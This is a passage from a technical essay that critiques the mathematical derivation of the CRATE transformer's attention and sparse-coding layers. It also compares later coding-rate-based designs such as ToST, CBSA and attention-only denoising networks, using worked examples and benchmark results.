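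### A better argument for a different layer

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the original problem and the LASSO is heuristic, and describe the choice as simple and reliable but "not backed up by rigorous theoretical justification". In an appendix they try to supply a justification with a method called majorisation-minimisation. It keeps $R$ in the problem and uses the bowl argument for safe gradient steps, but minimises the sum of the bowl and the penalty instead of the bowl alone.

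They first show that the gradient of $R$ changes by at most $\tfrac94\alpha$ times the distance moved, where $\alpha = d/(N\epsilon^2)$. This fixes the width of the bowl. To avoid the matrix inverse they then make two assumptions, that every token in $Y$ has length 1 and that all the tokens are at right angles to each other. Then $Y^\top Y = I$, the inverse reduces to division by $1 + \alpha$, and the step is

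$$Z^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big(1 + \frac{4}{9(1+\alpha)}\Big)Y - \frac{4\lambda}{9\alpha}\Big).$$

The coding rate now visibly stretches every token a little before the threshold shortens it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the tokens $(0.995, 0.1)$ and $(-0.1, 0.995)$ become roughly $(0.99, 0)$ and $(0, 0.99)$. Both lose their small entries and keep almost all their length. If $Y$ has no negative entries, this step cannot raise $\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_1 - R(Z)$, a guarantee the ISTA step lacks.

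To bring in a dictionary, Yu and colleagues observe that an orthogonal $D$ leaves $R$ unchanged, so the same argument works with $D^\top Y$ in place of $Y$:

$$Z^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big(1 + \frac{4}{9(1+\alpha)}\Big)D^\top Y - \frac{4\lambda}{9\alpha}\Big).$$

This resembles the ISTA step, but $Y$ no longer appears on its own, so there is no skip connection. The guarantee also now compares the result with $D^\top Y$ instead of $Y$, and rotating $Y$ into $D^\top Y$ can raise or lower the sum of absolute values. The argument holds for every orthogonal $D$, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

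The assumptions are also strong. The argument starts from tokens at right angles, which, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, already have the highest coding rate $R$ possible for their length. They expect orthogonality at initialisation because the subspaces are random then. This seems optimistic even for an untrained network, since random projections roughly preserve the angles between tokens. Two patches of the same blue sky will start out similar unless their position vectors separate them.

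Yu and colleagues trained a network with this alternative step. CRATE-Base, a 12-layer model, classified 70.8% of ImageNet images correctly with the ISTA step, 68.6% with the alternative, and 61.9% without the second half of the layer. Both versions of the step clearly improve accuracy, but the alternative, which has the better mathematical argument, improves it less.

### The layer in the code

The longer CRATE paper includes pseudocode for the whole network. Written as formulas, one layer is

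$$\bar Z = \mathrm{LN}(Z^l), \qquad Y = \bar Z + W\begin{bmatrix} P_1 A_1\\ \vdots\\ P_K A_K\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \bar Y = \mathrm{LN}(Y),$$

$$Z^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\bar Y + \eta D^\top(\bar Y - D\bar Y) - \eta\lambda\big),$$

with $P_k = U_k^\top \bar Z$ and $A_k = \mathrm{softmax}(P_k^\top P_k/\sqrt p)$. The ISTA step matches its formula exactly, once $\bar Y$ replaces $Y$. Most of the other parts differ from the derivation in some way:

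| | Derivation | Pseudocode in the longer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connection around attention | $(1-\kappa\gamma)Z$ | $\mathrm{LN}(Z)$, with weight one |
| Matrix that maps the heads back to $d$ dimensions | $\gamma\,[U_1, \dots, U_K]$ | An independent learned matrix $W$ |
| Attention scores | $P_k^\top P_k$ | Divided by $\sqrt p$ |
| Subspace bases $U_k$ | Orthonormal columns | No constraint |
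| Dictionary $D$ | Orthogonal or nearly so | No constraint, random at the start |
| Normalisation | Tokens assumed to have length 1 | LayerNorm before each half, with learned scale and shift |
| Source of $U_k$ and $D$ | Assumed known | Backpropagation from a task loss, separately for each layer |

For a step with $\kappa\gamma$ between 0 and 1, using a skip weight of one hardly affects what the network can compute, because the second LayerNorm cancels any common factor and $W$ can absorb the rest. It does affect the compression term $R^c$, which depends on the tokens' length. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) reports a simplified experiment in which the attention step with a skip weight of one raised $R^c$.

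The learned output matrix is harder to justify, because it lets a head write outside the subspace it reads from. Hu and colleagues write that it "sacrifices the mathematical interpretability" of the design. But when Yu and colleagues restored the subspace bases in its place, the accuracy of CRATE-Base fell from 70.8% to 63.3%, a larger drop than the change to the second half of the layer caused.

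LayerNorm interferes with the sparsity because it subtracts each token's mean, so the zeros that one layer produces generally become nonzero at the start of the next. In a standard block with LayerNorm before attention, the skip connection carries the unnormalised tokens. The original paper's pseudocode does the same, but in the longer paper's pseudocode the skip connection carries the normalised tokens. In both versions, every token still passes through the second LayerNorm before the ISTA step, so none gets through a whole layer unnormalised.

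The threshold is also far smaller than the worked example suggests. Both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ default to 0.1, so $\eta\lambda = 0.01$. With $D = I$, the token $(0.9, 0.1)$ would become $(0.89, 0.09)$ and keep both entries. Most of the zeros therefore probably come from entries that were already negative, which the ReLU removes whatever the value of $\lambda$. Accuracy was 70.8% with $\lambda = 0.02$ and 70.5% with $\lambda = 0.5$, so changing the weight on sparsity 25-fold made very little difference. Yu and colleagues also tried ordinary soft-thresholding, which allows negative entries, and accuracy dropped to 67.6%. That test doesn't isolate the effect of the sign constraint, because they also set $\lambda$ to 10, which raises the threshold a hundredfold.

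The dictionary's entries start as independent random numbers, and a large square matrix of this kind is not close to orthogonal. Any two of its columns are nearly at right angles, but the matrix stretches some directions strongly and almost flattens others. With the usual PyTorch settings for this initialisation, the eigenvalues of $D^\top D$ range from about 0 to about 8, whereas they would all be 1 if $D$ were orthogonal. The default step size of 0.1 is therefore just within the safe limit of 1/8 for the reconstruction error when training begins, but nothing keeps it within the limit as $D$ changes. Raising the step size to 0.5 cut accuracy to 66.7%, which is consistent with overshooting, but the experiment doesn't show the cause.

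### Forward optimisation and backward learning

Training does not use the sparse rate reduction objective. For image classification, CRATE adds a class token, an extra column that belongs to no patch, and passes it through every layer with the other tokens. A final linear layer turns the class token's last value into class scores, and training minimises the cross-entropy, a standard loss that is low when the correct class gets a high probability. The final values of the other tokens do not affect this loss. Those tokens influence it only through their effect on the class token in earlier steps, so the loss does not directly encourage a compact, sparse final set of tokens.

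Yu and colleagues call the forward pass optimisation and the backward pass learning. In the forward pass, each layer transforms the tokens to make them more compact under its model of the input, which consists of the subspaces $U^l$ and the dictionary $D^l$. The backward pass adjusts the subspaces and dictionaries. ReduNet, which needs no backpropagation, had no such separation. Yu and colleagues infer that the choice of task should matter little, since many losses will make each layer's model fit its input.

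That inference doesn't follow from the division. Backpropagation changes $U^l$ in whatever direction improves the classification. Plausibly, this often makes the subspaces a better description of the tokens too, but neither the loss nor the code requires it.

The separate parameters of each layer cause a further difficulty. Yu and colleagues have a good reason for them: every layer transforms the tokens, so the next one receives a different distribution and needs a new model of it. But the subspaces are part of the objective. With its sign reversed, the objective for layer $l$ is

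$$E_l(Z) = R^c(Z; U^l) - R(Z) + \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0,$$

and the next layer has a different function, $E_{l+1}$. Suppose every layer works perfectly and lowers its own function, so that $E_l(Z^{l+1}) < E_l(Z^l)$ for every $l$. It still doesn't follow that $E_{l+1}(Z^{l+1})$ is below $E_l(Z^l)$, because the function has changed in between.

In the example with two identical tokens on the first axis, $R^c$ is about 0.35 if the subspaces are the two axes. If the next layer's subspaces are the same axes turned by 45 degrees, $R^c$ rises to about 0.41, although neither token has moved. If the two layers came in the opposite order, $R^c$ would fall without any compression. Each layer's ISTA step also uses a different LASSO objective, with its own dictionary $D^l$, so a 12-layer CRATE takes one step on each of 24 different functions. ReduNet's matrices also change from layer to layer, but they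 all come from the gradient of one fixed objective.

$R^c$ can still decrease steadily across layers. If each new layer's subspaces fitted the incoming tokens at least as well as the previous layer's did, the change of subspaces would itself lower $R^c$, much as improving the dictionary lowers the error in alternating minimisation. But each layer uses the same subspaces for every input, and they are trained to reduce cross-entropy rather than to fit the tokens. Testing whether a layer compresses its tokens requires computing $R^c$ with the same subspaces before and after the step. A curve that uses each layer's own subspaces combines the effect of moving the tokens with the effect of changing the subspaces.

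## Where the derivation is exact and where it breaks

Even when the subspaces are fixed and have orthonormal bases, a single attention step may not reduce the compression term $R^c$. Whether it does depends on how closely the step follows the gradient and on a term in the derivation that is missing from the layer.

### One singular value at a time

Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the singular values of $P_k$, the tokens' coordinates in subspace $k$. Each one adds its own term to $R^c$, and an exact gradient step changes each independently of the others and leaves the directions that go with them alone. If the subspaces are mutually orthogonal, the heads don't interfere with each other either. A single singular value $s$ is therefore enough to test the step:

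$$f(s) = \tfrac12\log(1+\gamma s^2), \qquad f'(s) = \frac{\gamma s}{1+\gamma s^2}.$$

The slope is positive whenever $s$ is, so a descent step must always make $s$ smaller. There are three versions of the step to compare, each of size $\kappa$:

$$\text{exact: } s - \frac{\kappa\gamma s}{1+\gamma s^2}, \qquad \text{Neumann: } s - \kappa\gamma s\,(1-\gamma s^2), \qquad \text{no linear term: } s + \kappa\gamma^2 s^3.$$

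The Neumann version replaces the division with the first two terms of its series. The last version also drops the linear term, $-\kappa\gamma s$. In the full derivation, this term is $-\kappa\gamma Z$, which changes the skip connection from $Z$ to $(1-\kappa\gamma)Z$. Yu and colleagues include it in the gradient step but omit it from the layer, which they define as $Z + \mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$.

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the results are:

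| Update | From $s = 0.5$ | From $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.460 | 1.96 |
| First-order Neumann | 0.4625 | 2.6 |
| Neumann without the linear term | 0.5125 | 2.8 |

At $s = 0.5$ the Neumann step is very accurate. At $s = 2$ it goes the wrong way and is fifteen times as long as the correct step. Without the linear term, the step goes the wrong way at both values of $s$.

### How far the Neumann series reaches

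The Neumann gradient equals the exact gradient multiplied by $1 - (\gamma s^2)^2$. At $s = 0.5$ the error is about 6%. At $\gamma s^2 = 1$ the step is zero, and beyond that it has the wrong sign. Adding more terms to the series doesn't help there, because the series diverges. For $\gamma s^2 = 4$, the correct factor is $1/5$, but the partial sums are $1, -3, 13, -51, \ldots$

Hu and colleagues write the same approximation as a Taylor expansion of $R^c$, which makes the failure easier to see. With $x = \gamma s^2$, the expansion replaces $\tfrac12\log(1+x)$ with the lower bound $\tfrac12(x - x^2/2)$. This bound rises to 0.25 at $x = 1$, then falls without limit. At $x = 4$ it is −2, while the true value is about 0.80. Gradient descent on the bound from $x = 4$ therefore increases $s$. The guarantee of a safe gradient step requires an upper bound, because lowering an upper bound keeps the function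 down too, while lowering a lower bound does not.

None of the papers gives a typical value of $\gamma s^2$ in a real network, but the settings of Hu and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They use 196 tokens of 384 dimensions, six heads of 64 dimensions, and $\gamma = 1$. Before training changes its scale and shift, LayerNorm gives each token's entries a variance of 1, so each token has a squared length of 384, and the total for all 196 is 75,264. Six orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions divide this total among 384 squared singular values, so the average $\gamma s^2$ is 196. For random tokens, the values run from about 36 to about 484, all far outside the range where the series converges.

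At the average, $s = 14$, an exact step with $\kappa = 0.1$ gives 13.993. The Neumann step gives 287.

The tokens of a real image are less evenly spread than random ones, and some of their singular values could well be below 1. But the estimate agrees with Hu and colleagues' plot for random tokens, where $R^c$ starts at roughly 1,000. If every $\gamma s^2$ were below 1, $R^c$ could not exceed $192\ln 2 \approx 133$.

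Yu and colleagues derive the step for tokens of length 1. At that length, the average $\gamma s^2$ would be about 0.51 and the expansion would be much more accurate. They suggest in a footnote to their analysis of the second half of the layer that LayerNorm provides this normalisation at initialisation, but standard LayerNorm initially produces vectors of length $\sqrt{384} \approx 19.6$. Buchanan and colleagues also say in a footnote that the expansion is only meaningful when $Z$ has a small norm, and that normalisation such as LayerNorm can enforce this. LayerNorm could do so with a learned scale of about 1/20, but nothing in the training loss requires that scale.

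Even with unit-length tokens, the approximation holds only while the tokens are spread across many directions. Their squared singular values add up to 196, so if they occupy fewer than 196 of the 384 directions, the average squared singular value across those directions exceeds 1. The step is meant to concentrate the tokens in fewer directions, and the approximation gets worse as it does so.

The coding rate is also hard to interpret in the safe range, because the series is reliable only when the permitted error $\epsilon$ is so large that there is nothing left to compress. Since $\gamma = p/(N\epsilon^2)$, the average of $\gamma s^2$ over a head's $p$ directions equals the mean squared length of the projected tokens divided by $\epsilon^2$. If every $\gamma s^2$ is below 1, their average is too, so $\epsilon$ is larger than the typical length of a projected token. One could then replace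 all the projected tokens with zeros and stay within the permitted error without storing any data.

Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the approximation becomes "increasingly poor" as the sequence gets longer, because the matrix of scores can grow without limit while the true gradient does not. This happens because they set $\epsilon^2 = p/N$ in practice, which fixes $\gamma$ at 1 however many tokens there are. With a fixed $\epsilon$, $\gamma$ would shrink in proportion to $1/N$ and offset the growth.

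### The missing linear term

The objection from Hu and colleagues concerns the step without the linear term, and it holds for tokens of any size. They split the Taylor expansion of $R^c$ into its two parts:

$$R^c(Z) \;\ge\; \sum_{k}\Big(\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert P_k\rVert_F^2 \;-\; \frac{\gamma^2}{4}\lVert P_k^\top P_k\rVert_F^2\Big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The gradient of the first part is the linear term, $\gamma\sum_k U_kP_k$. Descending it shrinks the tokens. The gradient of the second part is $-\gamma^2\sum_k U_kP_k(P_k^\top P_k)$, which the softmax turns into attention. Because of the minus sign, descending the second part means making the tokens larger. In a full gradient step the two parts oppose each other, and for small tokens the shrinking wins. A layer that keeps the attention term and discards the linear one has removed the only part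 that compresses.

$R^c$ is half the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues of $I + \gamma P_k^\top P_k$, over all heads. Compression should bring these eigenvalues down towards 1. But for any step size, gradient descent on the quadratic part alone increases every eigenvalue that is greater than 1, so $R^c$ rises.

This argument strictly covers only the update before the softmax is introduced. Hu and colleagues tested the softmax version in a simulation, and $R^c$ rose at every layer. Part of that result can also be proved. Attention takes a query and returns a weighted average of the projected tokens. A query of zero weights all tokens equally and returns their mean. Replacing the zero query with token $j$ shifts weight towards tokens that point the same way as token $j$, so the output's component along token $j$ cannot decrease. Summed over all tokens, the inner products of tokens with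 their outputs are therefore at least $N$ times the squared length of the mean, which is never negative. So if the block uses the same $U_k$ to project the tokens and to add the output back with a positive sign, the total squared length of the projected tokens cannot fall.

That concerns only length, and $R^c$ also depends on how the length is distributed. But if the softmax divides every column by the same number, as it does for two tokens of equal length, $R^c$ cannot fall either.

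Both results require $U_k$ as the output matrix. The network that Yu and colleagues train instead has a free output matrix $W$, which training can give either sign. So the architecture doesn't force a trained CRATE to expand or compress its tokens.

### What the softmax replaces

The exact gradient step already has the form of attention, with no series and no softmax:

$$P_k \;\to\; (1-\kappa\gamma)\,P_k + \kappa\gamma\,P_k B_k, \qquad B_k = \gamma P_k^\top P_k\,(I + \gamma P_k^\top P_k)^{-1}.$$

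Column $i$ of $B_k$ holds the ridge-regression weights that predict token $i$ from all the tokens. Whatever the motivation for using it, $\mathrm{softmax}(P_k^\top P_k)$ replaces $B_k$, so it can be compared with these weights.

In one respect, the softmax matrix resembles $B_k$ more closely than the Neumann term does, because its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, like those of $B_k$, whereas the eigenvalues of $\gamma P_k^\top P_k$ have no upper limit. Buchanan and colleagues give a similar reason for using the softmax, which is to stop the scores from growing with the sequence. They describe it as one choice among arbitrary similarity measures, or kernels. It comes from Nadaraya-Watson regression, a standard method that predicts a value by averaging nearby examples.

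The two matrices otherwise have little in common. $B_k$ is symmetric, and its weights can be negative and need not add up to one, whereas softmax weights are always positive and add up to one in each column.

The difference matters most for tokens that point in opposite directions. Multiplying a token by −1 does not change $R^c$, because the token stays on the same line through the origin and takes the same number of bits to encode. For example, with two tokens of length 1 in a single head and $\gamma = 1$, ridge regression predicts two thirds of each token whether the tokens are identical or opposite, using a negative weight in the second case. Softmax attention returns the whole token if the two are identical and about 76% of it if they are opposite. The coding rate is the same in both cases, so it does not justify treating them differently. Perhaps a good network should do so, since a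 feature and its negation can mean different things, but that reason does not come from this objective.

The softmax does not become accurate as tokens get very small. If they also average to zero within the head, it becomes proportional to the Neumann term but is $N$ times too weak. With $N = 196$ tokens and $\gamma = 1$, attention would supply about half a percent of the correction in the series. For large tokens, the softmax stays bounded, but the series it replaces is no longer valid.

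Yu and colleagues call the whole derivation an approximation and give no bound on its error. They suggest that their denoising formula could become exact as the noise goes to zero, but they make no such suggestion for the attention step.

The remaining approximation, $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top \approx I$, is much less troublesome. It affects only the linear term, and shrinking all the tokens lowers $R^c$ (or leaves it unchanged) whether or not the subspaces overlap, so an error here changes the length of the step without reversing it. Yu and colleagues plot the inner products between the learned bases of a trained CRATE-Tiny and find that the subspaces are approximately orthogonal, more so in later layers. They scale every basis vector to length 1 before plotting, so the plot doesn't show whether training kept the lengths at 1.

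### Whether restoring the factor restores descent

The obvious repair is to put $(1-\kappa\gamma)$ back. With $\gamma = 1$, the step within a head becomes

$$P_k \;\to\; (1-\kappa)\,P_k + \kappa\,P_k\,\mathrm{softmax}(P_k^\top P_k),$$

so each projected token moves part of the way towards a weighted average of the tokens. If the softmax divides every column by the same number, and $\kappa$ is at most 1, this step cannot raise $R^c$. In that case the repair works.

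Even the full formula from the derivation does not lower $R^c$ for every input. For a head with one dimension and two tokens, at 2 and 1, attention returns about 1.88 for the first token and 1.73 for the second, because both outputs give most of the weight to the larger token. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the tokens move to 1.988 and 1.073. The smaller token grows by more than the larger one shrinks, so $R^c$ rises from 0.896 to 0.904. An exact gradient step of the same size would have lowered it to 0.882. The problem is worse for $\gamma$ above 1, because MSSA carries an extra factor of $\gamma$ that makes even identical tokens grow.

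The second LayerNorm also reduces the effect of the missing factor, because it cancels any common scaling. The layer's $Z + \mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$ is exactly twice the derived step with $\kappa\gamma = \tfrac12$. If the layer uses the derived output matrix and its skip connection carries normalised tokens, the ISTA step therefore receives the same input from both.

This suggests measuring $R^c$ both before and after rescaling. The example starts with a token matrix whose singular values are 0.5 and 2, so $R^c = 0.916$. Each update uses $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, and the whole matrix is then rescaled to restore its original sum of squared entries. The last row shows a variant that Hu and colleagues propose as a more faithful implementation, which keeps the skip weight of one but subtracts the attention term instead of adding it.

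| Update | $R^c$ after the step | $R^c$ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| First-order Neumann | 1.121 | 0.878 |
| No linear term | 1.206 | 0.880 |
| No linear term, sign reversed | 0.553 | 1.004 |

If we hold the overall size constant, the updates that went the wrong way now compress, and the sign-reversed update expands. For a fixed total, $R^c$ is lower when a few large singular values account for most of it. The first three updates either stretch the large singular value more than the small one or shrink it less. The sign-reversed update shrinks the large one more, which brings the two closer together.

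This toy calculation omits the softmax and rescales the whole matrix, whereas LayerNorm rescales each token separately, but it does make the sign objection more specific. The attention step as written raises $R^c$ by making the tokens longer. It may well lower $R^c$ relative to their length, which is the relevant quantity when a network normalises its tokens before every operation. In that case, the layers descend $R^c$ restricted to tokens of a fixed length instead of the $R^c$ used in the derivation, and the step would need a new derivation for that objective.

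### The designers' answer

Yu and colleagues never claimed that their simple approximations were optimal. In the longer paper, they add that a designer can replace any part of the construction and still have a white-box architecture, as long as the new part "maintains the same conceptual role".

This is a reasonable defence against the objection that the step is only approximate, since an inexact step can still lower the coding rate. It doesn't answer the objection that the step could raise the coding rate, because the attention step is meant to compress, and raising the coding rate does the opposite.

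Neither of the group's later accounts addresses the sign. The longer paper includes the factor in the gradient step but drops it from the definition of the layer without comment. The 2026 textbook does the same, although it is clearer about the limits of the Neumann series, and its derivation of the attention step doesn't mention the objection from Hu and colleagues. One result in the textbook does point towards the relative reading. For idealised data and a modified softmax, Buchanan and colleagues prove that attention with a skip weight of one improves each token group's signal-to-noise ratio at every layer. In that theorem the signal grows while the noise stays constant, so the tokens get longer as they get cleaner.

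## Later derivations from the coding rate

CRATE's attention step replaces a computationally intensive matrix inverse with a series that can diverge, then drops one of the series' terms. Later designs keep the goal of compression but avoid the series. Some change the compression term so that its exact gradient takes little compute, and others rest on a direct proof that attention separates signal from noise.

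### An upper bound in place of the series

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Token Statistics Transformer*, return to the older idea of groups, with tokens in place of whole images. Token $j$ belongs to group $k$ with probability $\Pi_{jk}$, and each token's probabilities add up to one. If $\pi_k$ lists the probabilities for group $k$ and $N_k$ is their sum, the compression term is

$$R_\Pi(Z) = \tfrac12\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{c}{N_k}\,Z\,\mathrm{Diag}(\pi_k)\,Z^\top\Big), \qquad c = \frac{d}{\epsilon^2}.$$

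The gradient still contains a matrix inverse. To get rid of it, Wu and colleagues prove that for any covariance-like matrix $M$ (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues) and any orthogonal matrix $Q$,

$$\log\det(I + cM) \;\le\; \sum_i \log\big(1 + c\,(Q^\top M Q)_{ii}\big).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the diagonal entries. Each is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of $M$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal exactly when $Q$ diagonalises $M$. For example, two identical tokens of length 1, halfway between the axes, have a coding rate of about 0.55 at $\epsilon = 1$. The bound gives 0.69 if $Q$ is the identity and 0.55 if $Q$ is turned by 45 degrees to line up with the tokens.

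With a learned matrix $U_k$ as the $Q$ of group $k$, a gradient step on the bound is

$$z_j \;\to\; z_j - \frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_k \Pi_{jk}\,U_k D_k U_k^\top z_j.$$

$D_k$ is diagonal, and its $i$-th entry is $c/(1 + c\,m_{ki})$, where $m_{ki}$ is the average squared $i$-th coordinate of the tokens in group $k$. With one group, $c = 1$ and $\kappa/N = 0.5$, a coordinate with a mean square of 9 shrinks by 5%, and one with a mean square of 0.25 shrinks by 40%. The step keeps the directions that the group uses heavily and suppresses the rest.

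Tokens affect each other only through these averages (apart from a normalisation in the code), so the layer computes no pairwise scores between tokens. An MSSA head with 4,096 tokens computes about 16.8 million such scores, whereas a head of this kind with 48 dimensions computes 48 averages. The time for a head therefore grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$. The usual multiplications by weight matrices remain, but they also take time linear in $N$.

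The memberships come from the denoising formula in the original CRATE paper. They are a softmax of $\lVert U_k^\top z_j\rVert^2$ over heads, and MSSA has no such softmax. The gradient treats the memberships as constants, although they depend on the tokens.

### How much of the bound survives training

This construction removes both the Neumann series and the softmax over tokens, and it has the right sign. If every token belongs wholly to one group and the memberships stay fixed, the step multiplies all the tokens in a group by the same matrix, $I - \frac{\kappa}{N}U_kD_kU_k^\top$. When the step is small enough, this matrix cannot lengthen any vector, so it cannot increase any singular value of the group's token matrix. The exact coding rate therefore cannot rise, even where the bound is loose and whether or not $U_k$ is orthogonal. With fractional memberships, the step multiplies each token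 by its own matrix, and the argument shows only that no token gets longer.

However, the network that Wu and colleagues train can learn the opposite sign, as CRATE can, because a free output matrix replaces $\frac{\kappa}{N}[U_1, \dots, U_K]$. The bound also weakens because each $U_k$ is limited to $p$ columns to save computation. The proof then requires every token with any weight in group $k$ to lie in the subspace of $U_k$, but a softmax gives every token some weight in every group. If the subspaces are orthogonal, only zero tokens meet the condition exactly.

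Two further changes affect accuracy. Before computing the memberships, Wu and colleagues rescale each coordinate across the tokens, which their Gaussian model doesn't require. They also replace CRATE's ISTA step with an ordinary feed-forward part. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the resulting network reached 91.2% accuracy. It reached 85.2% without the rescaling, 87.4% with the ISTA step, and 80.6% with the ISTA step and no rescaling.

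On ImageNet, the small Token Statistics Transformer (ToST) scored 77.9%, against 79.8% for ViT, the standard transformer for images, at almost the same size. With 10,000 tokens, its attention layers ran about ten times as fast as ViT's and used almost 100 times less memory.

For text, each token may use only earlier ones, so Wu and colleagues replace the averages with running averages. Each token's update is then a gradient step on its own function, the bound for the tokens up to and including itself. The combined update is no longer the gradient of any single function, because earlier tokens affect later ones but not the reverse.

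The text model lost more accuracy than the image model. On held-out web text, a ToST with 110 million parameters had a loss of 3.20, against 2.84 for OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million. A ToST with 304 million parameters did slightly worse than GPT-2, at 2.88, and one with 655 million did better, at 2.72. Wu and colleagues did not tune the training settings for ToST, so these figures may understate its performance. With 8,000 tokens, the base ToST took 46% of GPT-2's time and 24% of its memory.

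### Representatives and separate memberships

Wen, Huang and Li (2025), in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention*, look for a compromise between MSSA and ToST. Their attention layer, CBSA, extracts a few representatives from the tokens, takes a compression step on them, and broadcasts the changes back to all the tokens. CBSA reduces to MSSA if the representatives are the tokens themselves, and to ToST's operator if the columns of $U_k$ are the principal directions of every possible input, an assumption that Wen and colleagues call impossible.

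Wen and colleagues' objective requires the representatives' coding rate to stay within some tolerance of the tokens' coding rate in each subspace. If this holds before and after a step, the tokens' rate must fall whenever the representatives' rate falls by more than twice the tolerance. But the trained network does not enforce this requirement. It also replaces the inverse with a softmax, as CRATE does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this replacement reverses the sign of the step, and they let the learned step size take either sign to compensate.

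They also provide the fairest comparison of these operators, in which the networks differ only in their attention layers. All of them use the ISTA step, and the figures are ImageNet accuracies:

| Attention operator | Tiny model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| MSSA | 64.7% | 72.1% |
| CBSA without the compression step | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| CBSA | 63.2% | 71.4% |
| ToST's operator | 61.2% | 68.5% |

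Comparing tokens with each other seems to improve accuracy by a few points. CBSA did slightly better without the step that compresses the representatives, which fits poorly with the compression account.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective*, modify ToST by computing the memberships with separate learned weights and using them to switch off parts of the subspaces. In their experiments this raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.4% to 66.9% for the tiny model and from 77.9% to 79.0% for the small one. (Wu and colleagues had reported 67.3% for their own tiny model, which they trained with larger batches.)

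By the paper's theorem, the new objective gives a larger coding rate reduction than ToST's when both are computed on the same tokens. The new compression term is smaller because it leaves out parts of the subspaces, not because the tokens have changed. The theorem does not guarantee that a layer improves either objective, and a better score would not necessarily mean better predictions. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) shows that even features with the optimal coding geometry can fail to predict reliably in a new environment.

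### Denoising without a feed-forward part

*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of the signal-to-noise result in the 2026 textbook. Wang and colleagues take MSSA as given instead of deriving attention from a gradient. They remove the feed-forward part and study what a stack of such layers does to tokens from a known distribution.

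Their tokens form $K$ clusters of equal size, each with its own $p$-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces are mutually orthogonal. A token in cluster $k$ has the form

$$z_i = U_k a_i + \sum_{j \ne k} U_j e_{ij}.$$

The first term is the signal, whose coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The rest is noise with a smaller variance, $\delta^2$, and it lies entirely in the other clusters' subspaces. Each layer adds $\eta$ times MSSA to the tokens, with one change to the softmax: weights above a threshold $\tau$ become $\tau$, and all others become zero. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a cluster is the size of its tokens inside their own subspace divided by their size outside it. With high probability, for every cluster and layer,

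$$\mathrm{SNR}(Z_k^{l+1}) = (1 + \eta\tau)\,\mathrm{SNR}(Z_k^l).$$

Wang and colleagues call this a linear rate, which in optimisation means improvement by a constant factor per step. With $\eta\tau = 0.3$, the ratio grows about 23-fold over 12 layers.

In the proof, a token's score for itself in its own subspace is its squared length, which is far larger than its score for any other token. The softmax therefore puts most of the token's attention weight on itself, and the threshold, which is above one half, removes the rest. In the other subspaces the token contains only noise, so no weight passes the threshold and the head adds nothing. As a result, each token's signal grows by a factor of $1 + \eta\tau$ while its noise stays the same. Other tokens affect this only through the softmax's denominator, and no content moves between tokens.

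The theorem therefore supports reading attention as denoising, but it doesn't show descent on $R^c$, which these layers raise.

The theorem holds only if the weights $U_k$ are the subspaces that generated the tokens and stay the same in every layer. It also requires many tokens, subspaces of high enough dimension and weak enough noise. For 16 subspaces, the explicit constants in the proof require more than 33 million tokens and about 1,700 dimensions per subspace. The 102-million-parameter language model in the same paper has 16 heads of 64 dimensions and a context of 1,024 tokens. The constants are sufficient rather than necessary, and simulations with $\delta$ at 0.2 and 0.5 agreed with the theorem. But the trained networks use the ordinary softmax and learn separate bases for each layer, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them at any size.

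This approach drops CRATE's ISTA step, and with it every approximation behind that step. It also avoids the Neumann series, but keeps the tied weights, the orthogonal subspaces and the skip weight of one.

On ImageNet, the attention-only network scored 71.7% with 22 million parameters, against 79.5% for a CRATE with 39 million. A version with independent query, key and value matrices scored 69.5% with 15 million, against 72.4% for a ViT with 22 million. The language results help to separate the effect of tying the weights from that of removing the feed-forward part. The accuracy column is for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage:

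| Model | Parameters | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, tied weights | 102M | 24 | 25% | 4.65 |
| Attention only, tied weights | 182M | 36 | 29% | 4.22 |
| Attention only, independent weights | 122M | 24 | 38% | 4.19 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 12 | 40% | 4.13 |

Most of the gap seems to come from the tied weights, which are the part the derivation supplies. Attention with independent weights and no feed-forward part nearly matches GPT-2, although it needs twice as many layers.

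Wang and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that subspace denoising is "the core mechanism underlying transformer effectiveness". In the theorem, tokens exchange no content. A language model that worked this way couldn't use the earlier words of a sentence to predict the next one, so the trained models must be doing something else as well.

### Moving one term into the training loss

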